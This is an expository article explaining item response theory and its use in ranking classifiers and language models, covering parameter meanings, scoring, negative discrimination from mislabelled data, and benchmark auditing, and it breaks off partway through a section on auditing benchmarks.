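# Item response theory for evaluating machine-learning models: what it gains and what it can misrepresent

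## What is item response theory, and how is it applied to model answers?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. Analysts use it to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's properties, such as difficulty, from one table of right and wrong answers. Since about 2016, machine-learning researchers have fitted these models to tables where the test takers are classifiers or language models and the questions are test instances or benchmark questions.

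The theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, described a model with two parameters per question in 1952. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler one-parameter model in 1960. In his contribution to a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick, the statistician Allan Birnbaum put Lord's model into the logistic form that most people use today and added a parameter for guessing.

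Examiners adopted IRT because counting right answers works well only when everybody sits the same test. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews the cases where counting fails. PISA and TIMSS, two international school surveys, give each pupil only part of the question pool, and a computerised adaptive test gives different people different questions. Two pupils with the same count may then have faced questions of very different difficulty, and IRT lets examiners place both on one scale. The same problem arises in benchmarks when some models have answered only some of the questions.

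### Same accuracy, different answers

Suppose three language models, A, B and C, answer the same five benchmark questions. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |

A leaderboard would show the three models tied, even though A and C have the same result on only one of the five questions. An average weights every question equally and discards which ones a model got right. That does no harm if every question is equally good evidence of ability. But if question 4 cleanly separates strong models from weak ones, while every model has about an even chance of getting question 5 right, A's answers are stronger evidence of ability than C's.

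Such ties occur in real data. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used answers from more than 3,000 language models on a public leaderboard. Two of those models had the same accuracy, 0.833, on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6.

In IRT, each question is an item, whatever answers it is a respondent, and the table of scores is the response matrix. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2025) treats classifiers as respondents and test instances as items, so a 1 means that the classifier predicted that instance correctly. Whoever scores the answers decides what counts as correct. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), the items are prompts and a safe response counts as correct. The term "ability" comes from school testing and refers to whatever makes a 1 more likely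 across the items, which in the safety paper is a tendency to respond safely.

IRT uses a formula to describe a pattern that is hard to see in a raw response matrix but appears when the rows and columns are sorted by their totals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, sorts the results of 50 models on 100 leaderboard questions this way. The correct answers cluster towards one corner and become sparser towards the opposite one, because strong models solve nearly every question and weak ones solve only the easiest.

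### The item curve

The formula gives the probability that a respondent answers an item correctly, as a function of the respondent's ability, written θ (theta). For a language model that samples its answers, this probability is a real frequency, and the Stanford AIMS Lab points out that one can estimate it by asking the same question many times. A classifier that always gives the same item the same label has no such frequency. An older definition, from Birnbaum's *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968), covers that case because it defines the probability as the chance that a randomly selected respondent of the given ability answers correctly.

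Four versions of the formula are in use. Their names count the parameters that the analyst estimates for each item.

| Version | Chance of a right answer at ability θ | Item parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL (Rasch) | 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))) | b |
| 2PL | 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) | a, b |
| 3PL | c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) | a, b, c |
| 4PL | c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) | a, b, c, d |

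Under the 2PL, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as θ increases. It is close to zero when θ is far below b, reaches one half at θ = b, and levels off just below one when θ is far above b.

The difficulty b shifts the whole curve left or right. In the 1PL, a respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) fits the 2PL to the results of 24 language models that had to write proofs. One of its problems has a difficulty of about −0.68, so a model at θ = −0.68 has a 50% chance of writing a correct proof, and a model at θ = 0 has a higher chance.

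The discrimination parameter, a, sets how steeply the curve rises. At θ = b, the slope of the 2PL curve is a/4. With a = 2, moving from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it raises the chance of success from 12% to 88%. With a = 0.5, the chance rises only from 38% to 62%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of the respondent's ability. If a is negative, the curve falls and abler respondents do worse. Cardoso and colleagues treat a negative value as a warning about the item, while some analysts rule it out in advance. The tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) uses a starting assumption that keeps a above zero, so an analyst who fits the model this way will never see a negative value.

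The guessing parameter c sets the lower limit of the curve. A respondent with very low ability may still get a four-option question right a quarter of the time by guessing, so one might expect c = 0.25. In human testing, the estimates are usually slightly below one divided by the number of options, according to van der Linden in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*. A c above zero also raises the chance of success at θ = b above 50%. With c = 0.25 it is 62.5%, midway between 25% and 100%. Cardoso and colleagues describe b as the 50% point when they explain the 3PL, which is correct only if c is zero.

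The ceiling d lowers the top of the curve. With c = 0.25 and d = 0.95, even the most able respondent fails the item 5% of the time, and the chance of a correct answer at θ = b is 60%. Barton and Lord proposed the ceiling in 1981 to allow for careless mistakes by good pupils. Van der Linden judges that the 4PL "just has not made it" in educational testing. Lalor and colleagues teach language researchers a version with a ceiling but no floor, and call the ceiling "feasibility".

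### Where zero lies

The analyst has to choose where zero lies on the ability scale and how long a unit is, because no amount of answer data can determine either. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and so every predicted chance of success. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts usually give the abilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point for language models, and adds that an ability estimate does not automatically carry over from one population of respondents to another.

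An ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the calibration set, the group of respondents whose answers were used to estimate the item parameters. In an extreme case described by Van der Linden, a test taker who is among the best in one calibration and among the worst in another gets a positive ability from the first and a negative one from the second, even without estimation error. To compare abilities from two calibrations, an analyst has to link them through shared items or respondents.

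Researchers disagree about how much arithmetic the ability scale allows. On the θ scale, zero is a convention, so an ability of 2 is not twice an ability of 1. Rasch's original formula instead uses exp(θ) as the ability, which cannot fall below zero, and van der Linden notes that some people claim a true zero, and so meaningful ratios, for that version. There is also disagreement about differences in θ. In the Rasch model, a lead of one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every item, and the Stanford AIMS Lab argues that this constant rate gives the scale real units, much like degrees Celsius. In the 2PL, the multiplier depends on each item's discrimination, so the unit is only stipulated. Van der Linden is more sceptical, even about the Rasch model, because one can stretch the ability scale unevenly, change the formula to match, and fit the data exactly as well. On his account,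 such changes always preserve only the respondents' order, their percentile ranks within a group, and their chances of success on each item, so these are safe to report. A claim that one model's lead is twice another's also assumes a particular formula.

### How much an item can tell

A question that every model gets right cannot help to rank them, and neither can one that every model gets wrong. IRT turns this into a quantity, the item's information. The general formula, which Li and colleagues use to choose questions, is the squared slope of the curve divided by P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success at ability θ. The slope of a 2PL curve is aP(1 − P), so the expression reduces to

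information = a²P(1 − P).

P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so a 2PL item is most informative about respondents whose ability equals its difficulty. Its information there is a²/4, which is 1 for a = 2 and about 0.06 for a = 0.5. However, the steeper item is informative over a narrower range. Three units away from the item's difficulty, the information is about 0.01 for a = 2 and about 0.04 for a = 0.5.

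The approximate standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the test's total information, which is the sum of the information from each item. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11. If every item's difficulty matches the respondent's ability, that takes 12 items with a = 2 or 45 items with a = 1.

### From answers to an ability

Suppose for now that the item parameters are known and that a new language model answers the items. Let xⱼ be 1 if the model gets item j right and 0 otherwise. The maximum likelihood estimate of the model's ability is the value at which these answers would have been most probable.

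The probability of the whole set of answers is a product with one factor per item: Pⱼ for each right answer and 1 − Pⱼ for each wrong one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In the 2PL the logarithm of Pⱼ/(1 − Pⱼ) is simply aⱼ(θ − bⱼ), and the sum becomes

log-likelihood = Σ xⱼaⱼ(θ − bⱼ) + Σ log(1 − Pⱼ(θ)).

At the maximum the slope with respect to θ is zero. The first sum contributes Σ aⱼxⱼ to the slope and the second contributes −Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ), which leaves

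Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ) = Σ aⱼxⱼ.

The right side is the model's number of correct answers, each weighted by its item's discrimination. The left side is the weighted number expected from a respondent of ability θ. As long as the discriminations are positive, the left side rises steadily with θ, so the equation has a single solution, and a higher weighted score always means a higher ability.

The difficulties bⱼ no longer appear on the right-hand side. They still affect which θ corresponds to a given weighted score, but in the same way for every model that answered the same items. Birnbaum stated in 1968 that the weighted score carries all the information about ability in a set of answers, and that it "does not depend on the difficulty parameters". He illustrated this with a test of four items with discriminations of 100, 100, 1 and 1, where the first two items almost entirely determine the score and the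 other two only break ties.

Now give the five items from the first table some parameters.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination a | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Difficulty b | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Model B solved items 1, 2 and 3, for a weighted score of 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.5. At θ = 0.15, its chances of solving the five items are 0.84, 0.79, 0.52, 0.33 and 0.34. The sum of these chances, each multiplied by its item's discrimination, is also 3.5, so B's ability is 0.15. The same procedure gives the other models' abilities.

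| | Right answers | Weighted score | Ability (2PL) | Standard error | Ability (Rasch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5.0 | 1.17 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 3.5 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 2.0 | −0.69 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

C comes last although it alone solved item 5, the hardest of the set. Between θ = 0 and θ = 1, the chance of success on item 5 rises only from 32% to 44%, so solving it is weak evidence of high ability. On item 4, the chance rises from 27% to 73%. The 2PL can even reverse the order by accuracy. A fourth model that solved only items 2 and 4 would have a weighted score of 4.0 and an ability of about 0.43, ahead of B, which solved one more item. However, five items are too few to rank real models. The gap between A and B is about as large as the standard error of A's ability alone.

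In the 2PL, a model gains more from solving hard questions than easy ones only if the hard questions are also more discriminating. Li and colleagues explain the gap between their two WinoGrande models by saying that the higher-rated one did better on the harder items and that these were also more discriminating. Discrimination must explain the gap, because in the 3PL, which they use, difficulty by itself works slightly against a model that solves the hard questions and misses the easy ones. The weight of a right answer in the 3PL also depends on the respondent's ability, and by Birnbaum's result it is a / (1 + c·exp(−a(θ − b))). With a = 1 and c = 0.25, a right answer has a weight of 0.97 on an item two units below the respondent's level, but only 0.35 on an item two units above it, where a lucky guess is a likely explanation.

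In an invented 3PL example from Cardoso and colleagues, three of the five respondents each get three of five answers right, but their estimated scores differ. The one with the highest estimated score missed the hardest item, and the one who solved it came second. The discriminations of the items each of the three got right sum to 4.21, 3.98 and 3.77, in the same order as the estimated scores.

### When the ranking is just accuracy

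In the Rasch model every discrimination is 1, and the scoring equation reduces to Σ Pⱼ(θ) = Σ xⱼ. Only the number of right answers matters, which is why A, B and C all get 0.50 in the last column above. When every model has answered every item, the Rasch ranking is the same as the accuracy ranking, including ties.

When models answer different items, two models with the same accuracy can have different Rasch abilities. Suppose one model answers five items of difficulty −1, another answers five items of difficulty +1, and each gets three right. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but their Rasch abilities are −0.59 and 1.41. The ability estimate, θ, accounts for item difficulty and so places both models on a common scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives this as the reason for preferring θ to a raw pass rate when models answer different subsets of the prompts.

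The Stanford AIMS Lab argues that researchers who report average accuracy as a measure of ability are assuming the Rasch model, whether they know it or not, and should check that it fits. The reason is that, if ability and difficulty act only through their difference, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability only when the Rasch model is true. This argument applies only when someone reads accuracy as a measure of something beyond the questions tested. Reporting that a model got 60% of those questions right requires no theory.

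There is old evidence that items on human tests do not discriminate equally. Birnbaum cites five English-language tests taken by 3,805 people. The correlation between success on an item and the whole-test score had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.12 across items, and sampling error would account for less than 0.02 of that. Supporters of the Rasch model see unequal discrimination as a reason to repair the test, while supporters of the 2PL would rather keep the items and weight them.

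In all of these versions, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate for a model that gets everything right, because a higher θ always makes a perfect score more probable. This is a practical problem when strong language models are tested on easy benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* handles it by assuming beforehand that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards zero. Li and colleagues use a corrected form of the likelihood for their full-length tests. Under the normal assumption, the 2PL still ranks models by weighted score when the data are complete.

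### What the calculation takes for granted

In practice the item parameters are unknown, so software has to estimate them from the response matrix along with the abilities, a step known as item calibration. The probability of the entire matrix is the same kind of product as before, with one factor for every cell, and the software looks for the parameter values that make the observed matrix most probable. Some programs estimate each respondent's ability together with the item parameters. Most instead average over an assumed distribution of abilities and score the respondents afterwards.

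Writing the probability of the matrix as this product requires three assumptions, which Chen and colleagues state for tests taken by people. Unidimensionality means that a single ability accounts for a respondent's performance on all the items. Local independence means that, given that ability, a respondent's answer to one item does not depend on its answers to the others. Respondent independence means that, given the abilities and item parameters, one respondent's answers do not depend on another's.

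## What did the first studies on classifiers find?

Researchers who applied item response models to classifiers first had to check whether difficulty, discrimination, guessing and ability mean the same things as they do for pupils. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues planted errors in the data and added artificial classifiers of known quality, so that they knew in advance what sensible results would look like. An earlier study by three of them used only random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, and found, unsurprisingly, that ability rose with the number of trees.

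The new pool held 128 classifiers from 15 families, including decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour methods. The researchers varied the settings of each method to produce that many. They then added seven artificial classifiers. Three guess at random in proportion to the class frequencies, one always predicts the most common class, and one always predicts the rarest. The other two use the recorded labels, one to be always right and the other to be always wrong.

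The items were the instances of nine datasets, and the paper gives detailed results for two. Cassini is a toy dataset of 200 points in a plane, divided into three classes. The researchers added 10% random noise to it. Heart-Statlog has 270 heart-disease records with 13 attributes and two classes. The researchers trained each classifier on nine tenths of a dataset and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with each tenth in turn, so no classifier was tested on an instance it had trained on.

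The researchers then fitted a 3PL curve to each instance with a procedure that goes back to Birnbaum. The software starts with provisional abilities, such as each classifier's number of right answers, and uses them to estimate the item parameters. It then holds those parameters fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats the two steps.

### Negative discrimination and planted errors

As expected, an instance's difficulty closely tracked the share of classifiers that got it wrong. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call IRT overkill for anyone who wants only difficulty, since average error gives much the same information. Discrimination also reflects which classifiers succeed. If 10% of classifiers get each of two instances right, but they are the best classifiers for one instance and a random handful for the other, the instances have the same average error but different discrimination.

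In the Cassini data, 180 instances had positive discrimination and 20 had negative. The 20 were exactly the instances with deliberately added noise. A good classifier learns which region of the plane belongs to which class, so it gives a mislabelled point the label of its neighbours, which counts as an error. A poor classifier is more likely to match the wrong label by chance.

The effect is easiest to see in a two-class problem with two instances that have identical features but opposite labels. A classifier that always makes the same prediction for identical inputs gets exactly one of the two right. Their chances of success therefore add up to one, so if one instance's curve rises with ability, the other's has to fall.

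Negative discriminations also appeared in the heart data, to which nobody had added errors. They usually belonged to patients whose features resembled those of patients in the other class.

A follow-up presented in 2017 found the same pattern on text. In *Comparing supervised machine learning algorithms using item response theory models*, Curi, Candido Junior and Hartmann trained classifiers from 20 algorithms to sort 1,448 Portuguese texts into three school reading levels. They fitted a 2PL model to 188 classifier runs and got discriminations from −2.6 to 5.4, reading the negative ones as signs of wrong labels, noise or overfitting. The difficulty estimates ran from −427 to 110, although half lay between −3.6 and 0.5. The extreme values belonged to texts that nearly every classifier got right or nearly every classifier got wrong. Such values arise easily when a text's curve is flat. With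 a discrimination of 0.005 and a difficulty of −427, an average classifier has an 89% chance of success, and almost any other classifier has about the same chance, so −427 is not a useful measure of the text's difficulty.

### A guessing parameter that does not measure guessing

For four example instances from Cassini, the estimates of the guessing parameter were 0.18, 0.71, 0.0002 and 0.05, although one might expect about one third with three classes. The estimates for the other datasets were equally scattered and had no link to the number of classes or their proportions.

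The analogy with pupils fails because a weak classifier rarely makes a new guess on each instance. A classifier that always predicts the most common class is right on every instance of that class and wrong on all the others. A classifier that is always wrong scores below any floor we could set.

The fitted curves predicted the random classifiers' accuracy well on average. The classes made up 40%, 40% and 20% of the data, so a classifier that guesses in those proportions should be right 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36% of the time. Averaged over all 200 instances, the predicted chance of success for the three random classifiers was 35%, 36% and 36%. On single instances, though, the predictions ranged from 6% to 71%. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore treat the guessing parameter as an extra degree of freedom that helps the curve fit. They also suggest setting the zero of the ability scale at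 the random classifiers' level, so that a positive ability would mean "better than chance".

### Why the perfect classifier did not come first

The researchers expected the always-right classifier to get the highest ability estimate and the always-wrong one the lowest. On both datasets, however, many ordinary classifiers got higher estimates than the always-right one.

This can happen because of how the weighted score works: it adds up the discriminations of the items answered correctly. In the 2PL, a higher weighted score means a higher ability even when some discriminations are negative, because the slope of the expected score is Σ aⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ), and squaring removes the sign. Suppose a test has four items with discriminations 2, 1, 1 and −1.

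| Classifier | Right answers | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Right on everything | 4 | 3 |
| Misses only the last item | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong on everything | 0 | 0 |
| Right only on the last item | 1 | −1 |

The perfect classifier scores 3, and the one that misses only the last item, the negative one, scores 4. The classifier that gets only the negative item right scores lowest, below the one that gets every item wrong. If all four difficulties are zero, the perfect classifier's estimated ability is about 1.05. The classifier that misses only the negative item has the highest possible score, so its maximum likelihood ability estimate is infinite.

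In the 3PL, which the researchers used, each weight likewise has the sign of its item's discrimination, so a right answer on an item with negative discrimination still lowers the ability estimate. On Cassini, the always-right classifier answered 20 such items. A classifier that had learned the three true shapes perfectly would get those 20 items wrong and have 90% accuracy, but it would rank above the always-right classifier.

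When the researchers deleted the negative items and refitted the model, the always-right classifier came first and the always-wrong one last. Some of the trained classifiers now had an accuracy of almost 100%.

### Cleaning the test or suiting it to the majority

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues came to think that the original ranking was reasonable and that their expectation had been "a wrong premise". They argue that a classifier that gets everything right on noisy data has probably overfitted or, like their artificial one, been given the answers. This is convincing for Cassini, where the researchers knew that 20 labels were wrong and the always-right classifier reproduced all 20 errors.

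The heart data are harder to judge. A patient whose features look healthy but whose record says "diseased" may have a faulty record or an unusual form of the disease. In both cases good classifiers fail and poor ones sometimes succeed, so the response matrix cannot be used to tell the two apart. The researchers concede that they do not know whether deletion removes noise or odd instances with correct labels. If the labels are correct, deletion removes patients whom a doctor might particularly want a classifier to recognise, and a classifier that does recognise them loses its advantage over the others.

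Analysts cannot settle this from the response matrix, because it does not determine which end of the ability scale represents higher ability. Reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination leaves all predicted chances of success unchanged. Analysts choose the direction that makes most discriminations positive, so a negative discrimination means that, in this pool of classifiers, success on the item is associated with failure on most of the others. The same item could have a positive discrimination in a different pool.

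The leading classifiers' accuracy would rise after deletion even if every label were correct, because deletion removes instances they tend to miss. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the deleted labels were wrong, and an analyst who wants to clean a test has to check the flagged labels against other evidence, such as a second diagnosis.

The 2016 paper gives no general rule for deleting such instances. It says that deleting them may make ability a better guide than accuracy for comparing classifiers, but is more doubtful about deleting them from training data. Later researchers have often been less cautious, and Cardoso and colleagues report that in practice analysts discard items with negative discrimination.

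### Classifier characteristic curves

A single ability value does not show where a classifier fails. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore proposed the classifier characteristic curve, which plots a classifier's accuracy against the difficulty of the instances. To draw one for the heart data, they left out the instances with negative discrimination, sorted the rest by difficulty and split them into six equal groups. Each point on the curve is the classifier's accuracy in one group.

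All the trained classifiers did well on the two easiest groups, and their accuracies began to differ in the third. In the fifth group, the neural network and the support vector machine were still right every time, while two simpler methods had fallen to 81%. In the hardest group, the random forest led with 83%, ahead of the neural network with 81% and the support vector machine with 78%. The neural network had the highest overall accuracy, at 97% against 96% for the other two. But the hardest group, a sixth of the data, contains at most 45 patients, so the random forest's lead of two percentage points there amounts to one patient.

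The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an instance by looking at the most similar known cases, gave a clearer result. It was the best on easy and medium instances but the second worst on the hardest ones. The researchers infer that IRT difficulty here may partly measure how often an instance's closest neighbours belong to another class.

They also drew curves against discrimination, this time including the negative items. The support vector machine was among the best on items with positive discrimination and very bad on those with negative discrimination, and good classifiers in general showed the same reversal. The random classifier did best on the negative items because its accuracy hardly changed from group to group. The items with the highest discrimination separated the classifiers most, so a few of these items might be enough to compare two methods.

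The researchers hoped such curves would help people choose a classifier for each new instance, using one for easy instances and another for hard ones. Choosing this way requires predicting an instance's difficulty before knowing its label.

Three years later, Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues (2019) extended the work in a journal paper, *Item response theory in AI*. They repeated the experiments on a range of datasets and methods, and examined how the item parameters relate to existing measures of instance hardness. They also developed the characteristic curves as a way to compare classifiers. They stressed that the analysis is relative to a population of models, so an instance's difficulty is defined only for the classifiers in the pool.

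### Probabilities instead of right and wrong

Many classifiers give a probability for each class, and scoring each answer as 1 or 0 discards that information. *β³-IRT* (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019) instead models the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded class, and treats this as the response. If a classifier gives an image a 70% chance of being a 3 and a 30% chance of being a 5, and the recorded class is 5, the response is 0.3.

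In this model, ability θ and difficulty b both lie between 0 and 1, while the discrimination a can be any number. The response follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with the two shape parameters

(θ/b)ᵃ and ((1 − θ)/(1 − b))ᵃ.

The mean of a Beta distribution is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which gives

expected response = 1 / (1 + [b/(1 − b)]ᵃ · [θ/(1 − θ)]⁻ᵃ).

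For θ = 0.8, b = 0.5 and a = 2, the shape parameters are 2.56 and 0.16 and the expected response is 0.94. Lowering a to 1 reduces the expected response to 0.8. As in the 2PL, the expected response is one half when ability equals difficulty. The curve is S-shaped when a is above 1, but steep near both ends and flatter in the middle when a is between 0 and 1.

The formula can be rearranged so that the log-odds of the expected response equal a times the difference between the log-odds of θ and the log-odds of b. This is the 2PL curve with ability and difficulty on another scale. The variety of shapes, which Chen and colleagues present as a gain in flexibility over the logistic curve, comes from squeezing the ability scale into the range from 0 to 1.

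In the paper's first experiment, on students from 33 online courses, the new model predicted answers better than an older continuous model in every course. The researchers credit the new model's more versatile curves. But the version of the older model they tested predicts answers with the ordinary 2PL curve, so both formulas can produce exactly the same predictions, and the gap must come from the fitting. For the new model, the researchers drew each student's ability from a distribution based on that student's right and wrong answers, while for the older model they used a standard normal distribution. The older model's average performance was worse than that of a constant 50% prediction in 26 of the 33 courses, which suggests that the problem was more in how it was fitted than in its formula.

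The second experiment tested 12 classifiers, including three artificial ones with constant answers, on two synthetic datasets and a set of images of handwritten 3s and 5s. The researchers flipped 20% of the test labels. Instances near the boundary between the classes had high estimated difficulty and low estimated discrimination. Most of the instances with negative discrimination had flipped labels, and on clean test data none of the estimated discriminations were negative.

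The one condition was that the training data had to be nearly free of errors, because classifiers that learn from wrong labels have unreliable abilities too. But in the 2016 experiment on Cassini, the training data contained the 10% noise and the negative items still matched the noise exactly, so some noise is tolerable, at least in an easy problem with many classifiers.

The ability estimates barely changed as the researchers flipped more test labels, until about half were wrong. Ability also ranked the classifiers differently than other measures did. On the digit images, its rank correlation over nine classifiers was 0.83 with the average response, 0.33 with accuracy, and about zero with the Brier score and log loss, two standard scores for probability forecasts. Chen and colleagues explain that log loss penalises a low response even on a very hard or mislabelled instance, whereas their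 ability estimate adjusts for the instance.

Their results also show that ability is a poor guide for anyone who needs accurate probabilities. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, came third for accuracy and first for log loss but last for ability. Its average response, the mean probability it gave the recorded class, was only 0.56, although it was right 77.5% of the time. Ability closely followed the average response, which favours overconfidence. If a class is correct 80% of the time, a classifier that always gives it a probability of 1 has an average response of 0.8, while one that always gives it 0.8 has an average of only 0.68.

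### A model on a human scale

All these studies measure a classifier's ability relative to other classifiers. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, instead calibrated the items on people and then placed a language system on the human scale. The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" case).

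The researchers took 180 sentence pairs from an existing dataset. All five original annotators had agreed on the label for half of the pairs, and four of the five had agreed for the other half. About 1,000 crowd workers labelled each half, spending roughly 30 minutes each, and 983 and 976 remained after attention checks. The researchers removed six pairs by hand. They found that each label required a separate ability, so they built a separate scale for each and dropped items whose curves were flat or fitted poorly. This left 124 pairs, and no scale fitted the harder "implies" pairs.

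They then scored a neural network of a type called LSTM, trained on the same dataset.

| Sentence pairs | Accuracy | Ability | Percentile among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implies, easier | 96.5% | −0.13 | 45th |
| Contradicts, easier | 87.9% | 1.54 | 94th |
| Neutral, easier | 88.0% | 0.42 | 66th |
| Contradicts, harder | 78.9% | 1.78 | 96th |
| Neutral, harder | 83.0% | 0.44 | 67th |

The network had its highest accuracy on the easier "implies" pairs, but also its lowest standing among people, because people found those pairs very easy too. On the neutral pairs, its accuracy fell by five points from the easier to the harder set, while its ability stayed almost the same. Lalor and colleagues see this as the method's main attraction, since accuracy depends on which items a test includes. The accuracies in the table cover more pairs than the scales do.

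The percentiles are less exact than they look. Every item on the easier "implies" scale had a difficulty of −1.9 or lower, so the scale is not informative about people or systems near the average. With at most 30 items, the information formula gives a standard error of at least 0.49 at the network's level. One standard error either way spans about the 27th to the 64th percentile.

The items also differed from those in the classifier studies. The retained pairs had discriminations from 0.78 to 3.60, and none needed a guessing parameter, whereas the four example instances from Cassini had discriminations between 5 and 19. At 19, the curve makes nearly all of its rise within about a third of a unit of ability, so the classifiers split into those that almost always succeed and those that succeed no more often than the floor.

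Scoring a network this way assumes that items that are hard for people are also hard for networks, and that items that separate able people from less able ones do the same for networks. The method also requires collecting human answers, which Lalor and colleagues describe as a bottleneck in their 2024 tutorial. By 2019, Lalor's group had already turned to neural networks as respondents.

### Whole datasets as items

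An item can also be an entire dataset, an idea that the 2016 classifier paper left for future work. In *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity*, Pereira, de Queiroz and colleagues (2025) treated 509 classification datasets as items and 95 classifiers as respondents. A classifier gets a high ability if it does well on hard datasets. They also trained a model to predict a dataset's difficulty and discrimination from measures of its complexity, so the IRT model need not be refitted for each new dataset. They selected two benchmarks of 30 datasets each from the 509, one for variety and one for difficulty, as an alternative to the common practice of picking datasets from a repository more or less at random.

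When datasets are the items, the analyst has to decide what counts as a good result on each one. The 2016 paper notes that high accuracy is easy to reach when one of two classes is very common, and much harder with ten equally common classes. Cardoso and colleagues avoid comparing accuracy across datasets by keeping instances as items and fitting IRT to each dataset separately. They then treat each dataset as a tournament in which a classifier beats every other classifier with lower ability, and use a rating system designed for competitive games to turn the wins and losses into one ranking. They judged only 15% of the 72 datasets in the OpenML-CC18 collection to be truly challenging.

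*Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles, 2023) swaps the two roles, treating datasets as respondents and algorithms as items. It uses a version of IRT for continuous scores. The mathematics is otherwise unchanged, but each parameter has a new meaning.

| Parameter | Datasets as items | Algorithms as items |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Ability of the algorithm | Easiness of the dataset |
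| b | Difficulty of the dataset | With its sign reversed, how hard a dataset the algorithm can handle |
| a | How well the dataset separates algorithms | How sharply the algorithm's results change with the easiness of the dataset |

The exchange yields two parameters for each algorithm instead of one. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles call −b the algorithm's difficulty limit and 1/|a| its consistency. If a is negative, the algorithm does better on hard datasets than on easy ones, and they label it anomalous. They modified the fitting procedure because the standard one fails when a is negative. In their view, an examiner may drop a question with negative discrimination, but an algorithm that succeeds where the others fail has a strength worth knowing about.

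They applied the method to 30 algorithms and 105 datasets. None of the algorithms was anomalous. Random forest had the highest difficulty limit, at 2.06. The OLM algorithm was the most consistent and had the lowest limit, −1.18, because it did badly on nearly everything.

The difficulty limit can mislead when the curve fits poorly. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class, had the third-highest limit, 1.97. But in a plot of smoothed performance against dataset difficulty, its performance was never within 0.01 of the best algorithm's. The researchers' check of the fit showed that the model had overestimated how often naive Bayes gives good results. In the same plot, the random forest performed best over a range of difficulty containing 41% of the datasets, and LMT, another tree-based method, was within 0.01 of the best over a range containing almost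 90%.

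## Can it find faulty benchmark questions?

In the Cassini data, the instances with negative discrimination were exactly the ones with planted noise. Published benchmarks contain accidental errors, which can reorder a leaderboard. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, are invalid. The language model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second on GSM8K after a revision.

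Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work. MMLU, for example, has 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Researchers therefore use the response matrix to decide which questions a person should check first.

### The forced-ceiling test

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, excluding models whose answers nearly duplicated another's. In four of the benchmarks, an item is a request with two or four candidate answers, and the model has to pick the one the key marks as best. The other three contain ordinary multiple-choice questions in maths and science. Most of the models are general language models, but six are reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers.

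A model scores 1 on a question when its answer matches the answer key, even if the key is wrong. A wrong key therefore tends to produce a curve that falls as ability rises, as with the mislabelled Cassini points.

To test for this, Land and Bikel first drop 137 items on which the models' most common answer was tied or unusable, and 1,685 on which every general language model gave the same answer, because these items cannot show a trend. That leaves 19,164 items.

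Next they estimate the models' abilities. They use only the 16,300 items whose results correlate above 0.2 with the models' accuracy on the rest of their subset, because wrong answer keys would distort the scale. In this first fit, they set the floor at chance level and the ceiling at 1, and give all items in a subset the same discrimination. They then hold the resulting abilities fixed.

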